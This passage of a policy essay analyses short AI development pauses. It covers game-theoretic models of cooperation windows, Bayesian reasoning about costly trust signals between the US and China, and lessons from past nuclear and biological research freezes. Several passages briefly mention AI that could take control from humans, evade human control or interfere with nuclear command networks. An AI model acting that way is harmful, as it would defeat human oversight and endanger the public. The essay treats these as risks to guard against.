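|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring cost falls by about a fifth | Month 18.9 | Month 24.9 | 6.0 |
| Monitoring cost halves | Month 18.9 | Month 31.8 | 12.9 |
| Restart delay falls from two months to one | Month 10.9 | Month 14.8 | 3.9 |
| Restart delay falls from two months to none | Month 10.9 | Month 18.9 | 8.0 |

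Cutting the cost of monitoring by a fifth would therefore be enough. That seems possible for a system that has barely begun, though only savings that engineers and inspectors wouldn't have made anyway count as a benefit of a short pause. Shortening the restart by one month would not be enough on its own.

These calculations favor the alternative because they compare the short pause with a long halt that starts immediately, which supporters of a short pause usually think is unachievable. If the alternative is continued development, compute grows just as fast, but the leader's models also improve. In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months. A race would therefore use up less of the window than a long halt would, but it would also produce the more dangerous models that the halt is meant to prevent.

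The parties could avoid much of the downside by also freezing chip deliveries. In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stay at 12 months if both countries stopped adding chips. If compute instead doubled every three months, cooperation could last only until month 10.9. A freeze would also make the first count of chips easier, but it would cost companies more the longer it lasted.

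All this arithmetic uses Gan's model beyond its purpose, because Gan analyses one review date at a time during a continuous pause, not a short pause followed by a longer one. If companies resumed development between the two pauses, the gap between the countries, the state of safety research and the payoffs would have changed by the time the second began. Gan suggests that repeated agreements might make cooperation easier, because each country would have future dealings to protect, but doesn't calculate by how much.

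### How far to trust the model

Gan assumes the payoffs, and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The other national values are treated as illustrative too. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last.

Whether the threat to resume deters a breach depends heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The threat works only if the injured country would carry it out, which requires its payoff from racing (*R*) to be greater than its payoff from waiting (*S*). The original payoffs meet this condition, since racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But the separate scenario that Gan uses to simulate AI development is far more dangerous, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join the race, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring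 can deter a breakout.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and in this version the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. A six-month pause would end before the threat became credible, so it would have to rely on its early end date instead.

In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start. But the countries also gain less by avoiding the race, and at the original monitoring cost, cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

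This complicates the hopeful point in *The Closing Window*. Leaders who are terrified of advanced AI may well be more willing to answer a breach with sanctions or even force, but they should be less willing to answer it by building advanced AI themselves. The more seriously governments take the danger, the more they need penalties other than the threat to resume development.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for 36 months overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and, at month 39.6, still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can do something valuable with its temporary lead.

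In the model, inspection findings are always true and public, whereas real inspectors would face false alarms and disputed evidence. η also excludes the danger of revealing secrets to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider a major reason why arms control is rare. Satisfying both conditions only makes cooperation possible. A race remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will still cheat.

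An agreement could require both countries to do equal safety research and verify that they do. Gan estimates that this would make cooperation valuable enough to extend it from month 18.9 to month 25.5 in the original example. The model is most useful for comparing changes like this one with others, such as cheaper monitoring or a faster restart, and its dates deserve much less confidence.

### Setting limits by breakout time

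Breakout time is how long it would take someone who started breaking the rules to reach a forbidden capability. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Some advocates of an AI pause would set its limits the same way, by asking how quickly a well-funded team could get from the best permitted models to AI that could take control from humans or help someone cause mass casualties.

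One version of the proposal aims for an estimated two to three years, in the hope that the actual time is at least one year. The margin is wide because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. A better model can help researchers build its successor, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't speed up the next batch.

Gan's response window, unlike breakout time, is the time a rival needs to overtake a country that has stopped, whether or not the resulting model is dangerous. It matters to a government that mainly fears falling behind. A government that mainly fears a catastrophe will care about breakout time instead, since the danger would be the same whoever built the model. When permitted models are already close to a dangerous level, a breakout could cause a disaster before either country gains much of a lead.

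A fixed ceiling on the size of training runs protects less each year. If officials instead had to maintain a breakout time, they would compensate by reducing the number of chips one owner may hold or by withdrawing the most capable models. A weaker model with more chips might give the same breakout time as a stronger one with fewer.

Governments would have to estimate how many months of research separate a current model from a dangerous one, because nobody can measure this as inspectors can weigh uranium. Two governments could examine the same evidence and reach estimates years apart, especially if the stricter estimate would harm one of them more.

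Scher and colleagues consider having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decide against it because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their draft instead allows limits on annual chip production, so that no country can stockpile enough chips to leave the treaty and advance quickly.

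A limit on chips would also be the more practical tool in a short pause. Companies could delay deliveries for six months, but few would delete their best models for a pause that short.

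## What a kept pause shows about the other side

A government may keep to a pause because it fears being caught, or because it wants the pause to work. The second motive would make a long pause much easier to agree on, and some supporters of a short pause hope that keeping one would reveal that motive. Each side would have seen the other keep a promise and might then risk making a bigger one.

### Why the promise has to cost something

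The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), treats trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Nobody can observe that preference directly, and every government claims to have it. Governments learn more from a costly signal, an act that a trustworthy government would be willing to take but an untrustworthy one usually would not.

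Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deeper missile cuts than the Americans did, pulled Soviet troops out of Afghanistan and reduced his forces in Eastern Europe. These steps would have badly set back a Soviet leader who still hoped to expand, so Western governments gradually concluded that Gorbachev had no such hopes.

In Gan's example, neither country is trustworthy in Kydd's sense, because each would gain more from a successful breakout than from cooperating. Trust is worth building only if some governments prefer mutual restraint to winning. That is quite plausible with AI, since a breakout could end in a disaster that also harms the country that wins.

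### How much a kept pause should change anyone's mind

The numbers in this example are invented. The other government is sincere if it would keep a long halt for as long as its partners did, and an opportunist if it would break one as soon as a breakout looked likely to succeed. Suppose the two types are equally likely at the start. A sincere government keeps a pause 95% of the time, and the other 5% covers mishaps such as a company disobeying. An opportunist keeps a short pause 80% of the time, because a few months' delay does it little harm and a reputation for honesty will be useful later.

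Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a government that has kept the short pause is sincere:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 54%.

Months of good behaviour have raised confidence by only four percentage points. If the pause were costly enough that an opportunist kept it just 30% of the time, confidence would rise to 76%. A breach that everybody can see has a much larger effect:

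| Starting confidence | Type of pause | If it is kept | If it is visibly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Short | 54% | 20% |
| 50% | Costlier | 76% | 7% |
| 20% | Short | 23% | 6% |
| 20% | Costlier | 44% | 2% |

The bottom rows of the table are probably closer to the views that many officials in Washington and Beijing hold of each other. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the other side is not an opportunist would still think it more likely to be one, even after it had kept the more demanding pause.

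Repeating the short pause raises confidence less than it would if each pause were an independent test. With independent tests, seven kept short pauses would raise confidence from 50% to about 77%, slightly more than a single, more demanding pause does. But an opportunist patient enough to keep the first short pause will probably keep the next six for the same reason, and cheat when the stakes are higher.

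### Making a short pause more revealing

An opportunist gives up more in a longer pause, and more in a pause of the same length when AI is speeding up its own development. A government bent on winning would therefore be less likely to give up three months now than in 2023.

How much the parties learn from a pause also depends on its terms, because some requirements are much harder on cheats than on sincere governments. A sincere government that declares all its chips and admits inspectors loses some secrecy. An opportunist also loses the hidden cluster it was counting on, unless it lies and risks exposure. The parties could therefore learn more from a three-month pause with a full declaration than from a year-long pause without one.

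The terms of a pause can also be too demanding. Sincere governments worry about being exploited, and some would refuse to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres. If only 60% of sincere governments and 30% of opportunists would accept and keep the more demanding pause, keeping it would raise confidence in a government's sincerity to 67% instead of 76%. Declining it would lower that confidence to 36%, so a sincere but cautious government would look dishonest.

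### Cheating that nobody sees

The calculations so far assume that inspectors catch every breach. An undetected breach looks exactly like compliance, so the other side's clean record is worth only as much as the checks behind it. Starting again from even odds:

| Chance that inspectors catch a breach | Confidence after a clean short pause | Confidence after a clean costlier pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
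| 50% | 52% | 60% |
| 90% | 54% | 72% |
| 100% | 54% | 76% |

Without any checks, officials learn nothing about the other side from a pause, even one that would take a large sacrifice to keep. If they overrate their inspectors, they will credit the other side with restraint it may not have shown.

Better checks can make everyone confident that an opportunist complied while revealing little about why. An opportunist that expects inspectors to catch it will keep the more demanding pause out of fear, so the chance that it complies rises from 30% back towards 80%.

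That may be good enough, because how much trust a government needs depends on what it could lose. In Kydd's theory, a government cooperates once its confidence passes a threshold set by the possible gains and losses. Suppose a government would lose twice as much from being cheated in a long halt as it would gain from a successful one, and that an opportunist would certainly cheat. The government should then sign only if it is at least 67% confident that the other side is sincere. A kept short pause leaves its confidence at 54%, which is too low. But if inspectors could catch a breach early enough to cut the loss to half the gain, the threshold would drop to 33%, and the government could sign at 50% confidence without first testing the other side with a short pause.

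Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. She argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and that the two countries can agree on these without trusting each other. On these numbers, she is right about where to focus, because a short pause that moderately improves inspections does more for a long halt than one that only demonstrates good faith.

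### Small steps and replies

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood suggested a way for enemies to begin reducing tension without trusting each other. One side announces a small concession and carries it out on schedule, whatever the other side has promised. It makes the step easy to check, invites the other side to reply in a way it chooses, and keeps enough strength to defend itself if the other side takes advantage. If the reply is friendly, the first side takes a larger step. Osgood called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

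In Kydd's theory, the first step is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an opportunist can also make a concession small enough to be safe. Most of the evidence comes later, as the steps become larger and the other side keeps matching them. For AI, a country might first publish how its companies divide their compute, then open one data centre to foreign inspectors, then stop its largest training runs for six weeks. But four rounds of three months each would take a year, during which better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a cheat needed.

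A pause by one company can follow similar logic. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a leading company stops its capability research, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, moves staff to safety work or products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, and argues that Alexander's objections fail against a pause with these conditions.

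Irving concedes that the conditional version isn't easier to sell in every way. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals are responding, and companies rarely do that. Governments would have the same problem. If the United States paused for three months and China said nothing, the silence could mean that China was refusing, that it was suspicious, or that its bureaucracy needed more time.

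### Whether the United States should pause first

People began arguing directly about pausing as a signal to China at the end of November 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that companies slow down, that democratic governments help them coordinate, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

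A day later, the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to signal seriousness to China. In this plan, the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

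They disagree partly about how much time safety requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. If Amodei is right, the United States might get most of the time it needs by itself. If Lifland is right, it has to persuade Beijing, so it matters a great deal what a pause would convey. (Amodei runs a company that would lose money in a pause, though he is also asking for laws that would constrain it.)

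An American pause could be fairly strong evidence that the US government is not determined to dominate AI. A government with that aim would be unlikely to halt research while it was ahead and progress was accelerating.

However, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can run research below full speed without losing its lead. He sees the country's real advantage as having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which amounts to a lead of several years, rather than its research lead of a few months. The slowdown he describes would let companies keep selling AI, so it is milder than what Lifland wants. Still, the more convincingly American officials tell Congress that slowing down sacrifices little, the less their restraint proves to China. If American companies also kept installing chips during the pause, they would restart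 with a bigger advantage than before. Freezing chip deliveries would make the signal much more credible.

Export controls make the message of a pause even less clear. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. They also quote Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States were also restricting China's access to frontier chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see a pause combined with tighter chip controls as an attempt to preserve America's lead.

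Chinese readers have also been suspicious of companies' motives. Anthropic said in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai correctly described the proposal as conditional and collective, then placed it within a broader company strategy that also covers defence work, cybersecurity and lobbying. An actual pause would be harder to explain away than a proposal, but Beijing would still learn more from it about Anthropic than about the White House.

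Many people who want a pause don't want America to go first. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps asking for a mutual, enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent keeps hearing a call for America to pause alone. An American pause also looks unlikely for now. The day after Amodei's September essay, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" as he played down calls for the government to slow AI.

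### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials have accepted talks about AI risks, but in the statements reported this autumn they did not commit to a pause or to admitting inspectors. In September, the foreign ministry complained about fearmongering when asked about Amodei's essay, which had called for continued limits on China. The ministry also said that all parties should work together on AI. Castillo and Chan add that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

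At a summit in Washington on 24 and 25 September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. It also expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

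Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* noted that in May, Beijing presented a new AI dialogue as a formal result of that month's summit, but Washington was slow to issue a matching statement. Such statements demand even less of a government than a short pause does, and the two governments have had trouble making them at the same time.

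Researchers have gone further than officials. In a joint Chinese and Western paper published by the Safe AI Forum in November, Shih and colleagues examine past cooperation for lessons about what the United States and China could and could not verify. They say verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, but broad aims first have to become concrete claims that somebody can check.

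They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Examples could be auditors inside a company, cryptographic proofs of inference, and devices on data-centre cables. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

Shih and colleagues want researchers to develop checks first, so that governments can be more confident in later commitments. Supporters of a short pause usually have the opposite order in mind. The Bayesian example supports developing checks first, because a government earns no trust by keeping a promise that nobody can check. The paper doesn't bind either government, but it shows that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on how to frame the problem.

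### Working habits

Even well-founded trust in a government's intentions may not last. A new leader can take over, or the same leader may be sincere in a calm period and much less so when a rival seems close to a breakthrough. A long halt might span several American presidencies, and the good faith one president showed during a three-month pause would not bind later presidents.

Working habits depend less on who is in charge. Officials would know whom to call when a check failed, what records to ask for, and how long an honest answer usually takes. Inspectors would have seen enough harmless faults to recognise one. In a crisis, these habits would help a sincere government avoid being mistaken for a cheat, even if the two sides still distrusted each other.

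Such mistakes could be very dangerous. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a warning from a US–China dialogue that helps inform official talks. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Officials who had already handled a few false alarms together would be better prepared to make that decision.

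Some of these habits can form without a pause. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, through official talks and, on less sensitive subjects, through unofficial ones. Testing methods are fairly easy to share, but a pause would also give the countries practice cooperating when they have something to lose. When an inspector asks to see a locked room, for example, the host must give something up to agree, and both sides learn how the other behaves when it would rather say no.

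The habits fade if the contact stops. The parties could prevent some of this by agreeing at the start to continue inspections after the pause, even if only at a few sites. They could also give part of the work to countries without frontier companies. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* makes this case for Australia, which would have no leading laboratories to favour and little use for a rival's secrets. Australia already hosts 21 stations in the global network that monitors for nuclear tests, and has an office that specialises in nuclear and chemical safeguards. The article acknowledges that Beijing would not regard an American ally as neutral, so Australians would probably have to work within a larger international team. But such a team would keep its staff and procedures when relations between Washington and Beijing worsened.

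## What earlier short freezes left behind

Governments and scientists have temporarily frozen dangerous work several times since the 1950s, mostly on nuclear weapons and later on engineered microbes. These freezes are the nearest thing to a test of Grace's claim that the machinery for pausing stays in place once built. The useful questions about each are what stopped and for how long, who checked, whether checking improved afterwards, and whether the freeze was the reason. Longer agreements followed some of the freezes, but that alone proves little, because governments that already want a long agreement often start with a short one.

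### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was alarming people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a very large series of tests nine days earlier, and President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. But he proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect a secret test, and the Soviets eventually agreed.

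Tests in the air or under water were fairly easy to detect, but a deep underground test was much harder because its only sign at a distance is a tremor that can look like an earthquake. That August the scientists recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists expected the network to detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after the recommendation, Eisenhower proposed to stop testing for a year from 31 October. All three countries tested heavily in the weeks before then.

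Nobody ever built the network. The moratorium started without agreed inspections and lasted 34 months, while diplomats argued about who would staff the posts and how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The United States wanted about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, which offered three. By early 1963 the Americans would have accepted eight, and perhaps five or six, but the Soviets would not go above three.

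Secrecy was a large part of the trouble. Eisenhower hoped inspections would help open up Soviet society, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict, in which one side needs more access than the other can safely give.

Verification also seemed to get harder once the talks had begun. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that, according to new data, the network would reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. A government seismologist then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the true number was approximately zero. In 1959 the experts had usable data from only a few underground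 explosions.

The American government responded by paying for research. Before 1960, it had spent only about $0.7 million a year on seismology. A panel led by Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on better detection, and the government did so, mainly through a programme called Project Vela. The money helped build a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs. By 1962, Vela's results suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union would be above the size limit the negotiators had been using.

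The moratorium deserves some of the credit, because the accompanying talks showed how little anyone knew about detection. But it also hindered detection research. Vela's researchers wanted to set off small nuclear explosions to study detection. The Soviets objected that these could double as weapons tests, a fair worry because the Pentagon planned to add studies of weapons effects. The two sides never agreed on safeguards, so the researchers had to use chemical explosions instead.

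Richards and Zavales conclude that seismic monitoring improved most after 1963, when seismologists were observing real underground tests. The most useful method tells earthquakes from explosions by comparing two kinds of wave, because an earthquake sends much stronger waves along the earth's surface than an explosion of similar size. This method came too late to help the negotiators, but by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963.

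AI inspectors could run into the same problem, because a pause that stops all training would leave them none to practise detecting. The parties could agree beforehand to allow a few known training runs for calibration, but they would also have to agree on what happens to the resulting models. Otherwise, the runs would look like a way around the pause.

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its largest test series yet during a crisis over Berlin. It had obviously been preparing for some time, and an American panel later concluded that it had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The American laboratories were badly prepared, and their government had not even let them buy cable in case that looked like a plan to resume testing. In Gan's terms, the Soviets had used the pause to shorten the time they needed to restart, while the Americans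 had let their own restart time grow.

The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, two years before the treaty that people sometimes describe as making it permanent. The superpowers held more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could already detect from outside the other's territory. Its negotiators left out inspections, so they also had to leave out underground tests. Public concern about testing faded after the treaty, but countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

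The treaty still led to better monitoring. American military chiefs supported it on condition that the government improve its ability to detect violations. That year DARPA, the military research agency that ran Vela, launched its first pair of satellites to watch for explosions in the atmosphere.

### The interim deal with Iran, 2013–15

The closest precedent for a short pause that leads to a long agreement is the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (Britain, France, Germany, the United States, Russia, China and the European Union). In return for limited relief from sanctions, Iran promised that for six months it would not enrich uranium above 5% or expand its main nuclear sites. It could keep enriching at lower levels and continue its existing research.

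Unlike the test moratorium, this freeze included inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, gained daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. It also gained managed access to the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Iran had never allowed this before. Access to the workshops mattered because a secret enrichment plant would need a supply of centrifuges, much as a secret AI training run would need chips.

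The parties extended the freeze to November 2014 and then to the end of June 2015, as UN News' *Iran* (2014) reported. They reached a long-term agreement that July, almost 20 months after the first deal. IAEA (2016) figures compare the work involved with that of ordinary inspections in Iran before 2014:

| | During the interim freeze | Under the 2015 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 78% more | 120% more |
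| Days in the field | 90% more | 100% more |
| Annual cost | 2.2 times as much | 2.3 times as much |

The interim freeze accounted for about two-thirds of the eventual increase in staff, and about nine-tenths of the increase in field days and cost. The IAEA estimated that the first six months would cost only about €6 million extra, roughly the price of a few hundred H100s.

Iran's interim nuclear freeze is the best evidence that a short pause can build verification capacity. Its terms quickly gave inspectors access to new places. The agreement that followed, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *JCPOA* (2015), then turned managed visits to the centrifuge workshops into 20 years of planned surveillance.

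However, the IAEA already had a basic inspection agreement with Iran, dating from 1974, as well as trained staff, tested equipment and long experience of the main sites. This let it double its effort in months. An AI inspectorate would first have to recruit people and decide what they should inspect. Both sides in the Iran talks also wanted a longer deal before the freeze began, and they agreed to the freeze in order to negotiate one.

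The long agreement lasted less than three years in its original form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, Iran was exceeding the limits by July 2019, and in February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and carried out further strikes in 2026.

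By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to a statement by four Western governments reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran declared an enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

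The IAEA has inspectors ready to return, so much of the capacity survives at its Vienna headquarters. But the inspectors aren't allowed in, so their knowledge of where things are has gone out of date. An abandoned register of AI chips would go out of date even faster.

### The North Korean freeze, 1994–2002

In 1992 and 1993, IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to settle the matter and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. War seemed possible, but under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze five plants that together could produce material for bombs. The United States promised to arrange for two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and for fuel oil in the meantime.

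Inspectors arrived within about a month and confirmed that the three working plants had shut down and construction of two more reactors had stopped. They then kept a continuous presence for eight years. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how the inspectors used seals, cameras and visits at as little as 20 minutes' notice.

The auditors found that the freeze on operations and construction was holding, but that North Korea would not let inspectors put instruments on its nuclear waste tanks, wipe surfaces for samples, or regularly visit some of the support buildings. North Korea also said it had made only about half the graphite blocks for a reactor due for completion in 1995, and the inspectors could not rule out a hidden supply. Each month it briefly ran some of its plutonium-separating equipment, while inspectors watched, to keep it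 in working order in case the agreement collapsed.

Meanwhile, evidence of North Korea's earlier plutonium production was disappearing. The agreement let the country postpone a full check of that production until builders had finished a large part of the new reactor project, which ran late. Short-lived isotopes in the old fuel were decaying, and reconstructing the old reactor's output became harder and more expensive each year.

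An AI pause could lose evidence in a similar way if inspectors waited to examine past training runs, because logs get deleted and chips change owners. In the first week of the pause, operators could give inspectors hashes (data fingerprints) of their existing records, so that inspectors could detect any later change.

The freeze also covered only the plants the negotiators had listed. In late 1997 American intelligence analysts suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear site at Kumchangri, about 25 miles from the frozen plants (Congressional Research Service, 2002). American visitors found empty tunnels there in 1999. But North Korea was cheating elsewhere. It had begun a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb.

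The Agreed Framework collapsed over that programme. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted having it, and the fuel shipments stopped soon afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. In December North Korea cut most of the seals on the frozen reactor (IAEA, 2002) and expelled the inspectors. Only two were left at the site by then, according to the Mail & Guardian. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

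Inspectors returned for a time under a later deal, which broke down partly over whether they could take samples (Congressional Research Service, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy*). North Korea had also refused to allow sampling in the 1990s. It expelled the inspectors again in 2009, and the IAEA now relies on satellite images and public sources. In November 2026, the IAEA reported that North Korea had finished the outside of another extension to an enrichment plant, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

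The freeze kept those plants from producing new plutonium for eight years, which was worthwhile, and someone who mainly wants delay could call it a success. But it did little for verification. Years of working side by side did not make North Korea noticeably more willing to grant access, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes contact alone will build trust.

### The pause on gain-of-function research, 2014–17

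In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. These are called gain-of-function experiments because they give a virus a new or stronger ability. Biologists had been arguing about them since 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. Several accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 then pushed the government to act.

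Checking was fairly simple because the government was funding the research. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, read the grants and decided which ones the pause covered. They identified 21 projects and later let 10 continue as exceptions. The pause did not bind laboratories that used private or foreign money.

The pause had no fixed end date. The government said it would last until there was a new policy on such research, and officials began writing one. A federal advisory board held public meetings, a contractor produced a long study of the risks and benefits, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, after 38 months, the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

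Here the pause fairly clearly caused the result. Virologists wanted their grants back and could not have them until officials finished writing the rules, so everyone had a reason to keep working. In 2023, David Manheim proposed a similar pause for AI, one that would last until a particular institution existed. The drawback is that officials took more than three years to write rules for a very small field.

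The review system was also weaker than it looked, because a panel of health officials examined a proposal only if NIH staff referred it, and the staff referred just a handful in the first five years. The government issued broader rules in 2024. In May 2025, shortly before they were due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write another policy.

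This may lend some support to Grace's argument, since the second halt needed only a presidential order and covered more than the first. But the suspicion that Covid had come from a laboratory probably did more to cause the second halt than any skill officials had gained from the first. The United States was stopping much the same research 11 years later because the first pause had not produced a system that people trusted.

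### Recombinant DNA and the 1992 test moratorium

Scientists arranged the recombinant DNA pause themselves. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks better. Nobody policed the request, but few laboratories could do the work, and as far as anyone knows they complied.

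In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the paused experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier ones. NIH turned this agreement into formal guidelines in 1976, and research institutions set up biosafety committees that still exist. The pause gave the scientists a reason to hurry, but they wanted the research to restart and built a system to supervise it. They would have found it much harder to agree on a way to keep the research stopped.

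When the United States paused nuclear testing in 1992, most of the knowledge needed to verify a test ban already existed. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test in 1990, and Congress imposed a nine-month halt that President Clinton later extended. Negotiators began work on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in January 1994 and opened it for signature in September 1996.

Richards and Zavales were writing while those talks were under way. They describe a planned network of about 50 sites, due for a trial in 1995, that should detect more than experts in 1960 had expected from a much denser network. By then, seismologists had spent three decades monitoring real tests. The moratorium gave governments the political opportunity to use what seismologists had learned.

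The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because the United States and several other countries whose approval it needs have not ratified it. Its organisation has still built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which has detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests. Countries have kept paying for the network for 30 years.

### Where the lasting gains came from

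| Freeze | Length | Who checked | What remained afterwards | Main source of the gain | Longer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 34 months | Nobody by agreement | Much better seismology | Research funding, prompted by the talks | Partial ban in 1963 |
| Iran, 2013–15 | Almost 20 months | IAEA | Twice the inspection effort and access to workshops, until 2021 | The terms of the freeze | Yes, in 2015, but it collapsed |
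| North Korea, 1994–2002 | 8 years | IAEA | Very little | None | No |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | 38 months | The funding agency | A weak review procedure | The pause | New rules, no ban |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 7 months | The scientists | Guidelines and local committees | Negotiation, with the pause as a deadline | New rules, no ban |
| US nuclear tests, from 1992 | 4 years until the treaty | Other countries, from a distance | A worldwide monitoring network | Earlier research, then the treaty | Signed in 1996, never in force |

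The biggest technical gains came from research funding. Seismologists needed about a decade and a great deal of money to learn to tell explosions from earthquakes, and they did most of that work while countries were testing. Nothing in these cases suggests that a few months' pause would by itself speed up the AI tools that are still years away, such as tamper-resistant meters and verified training, but governments could fund those tools now.

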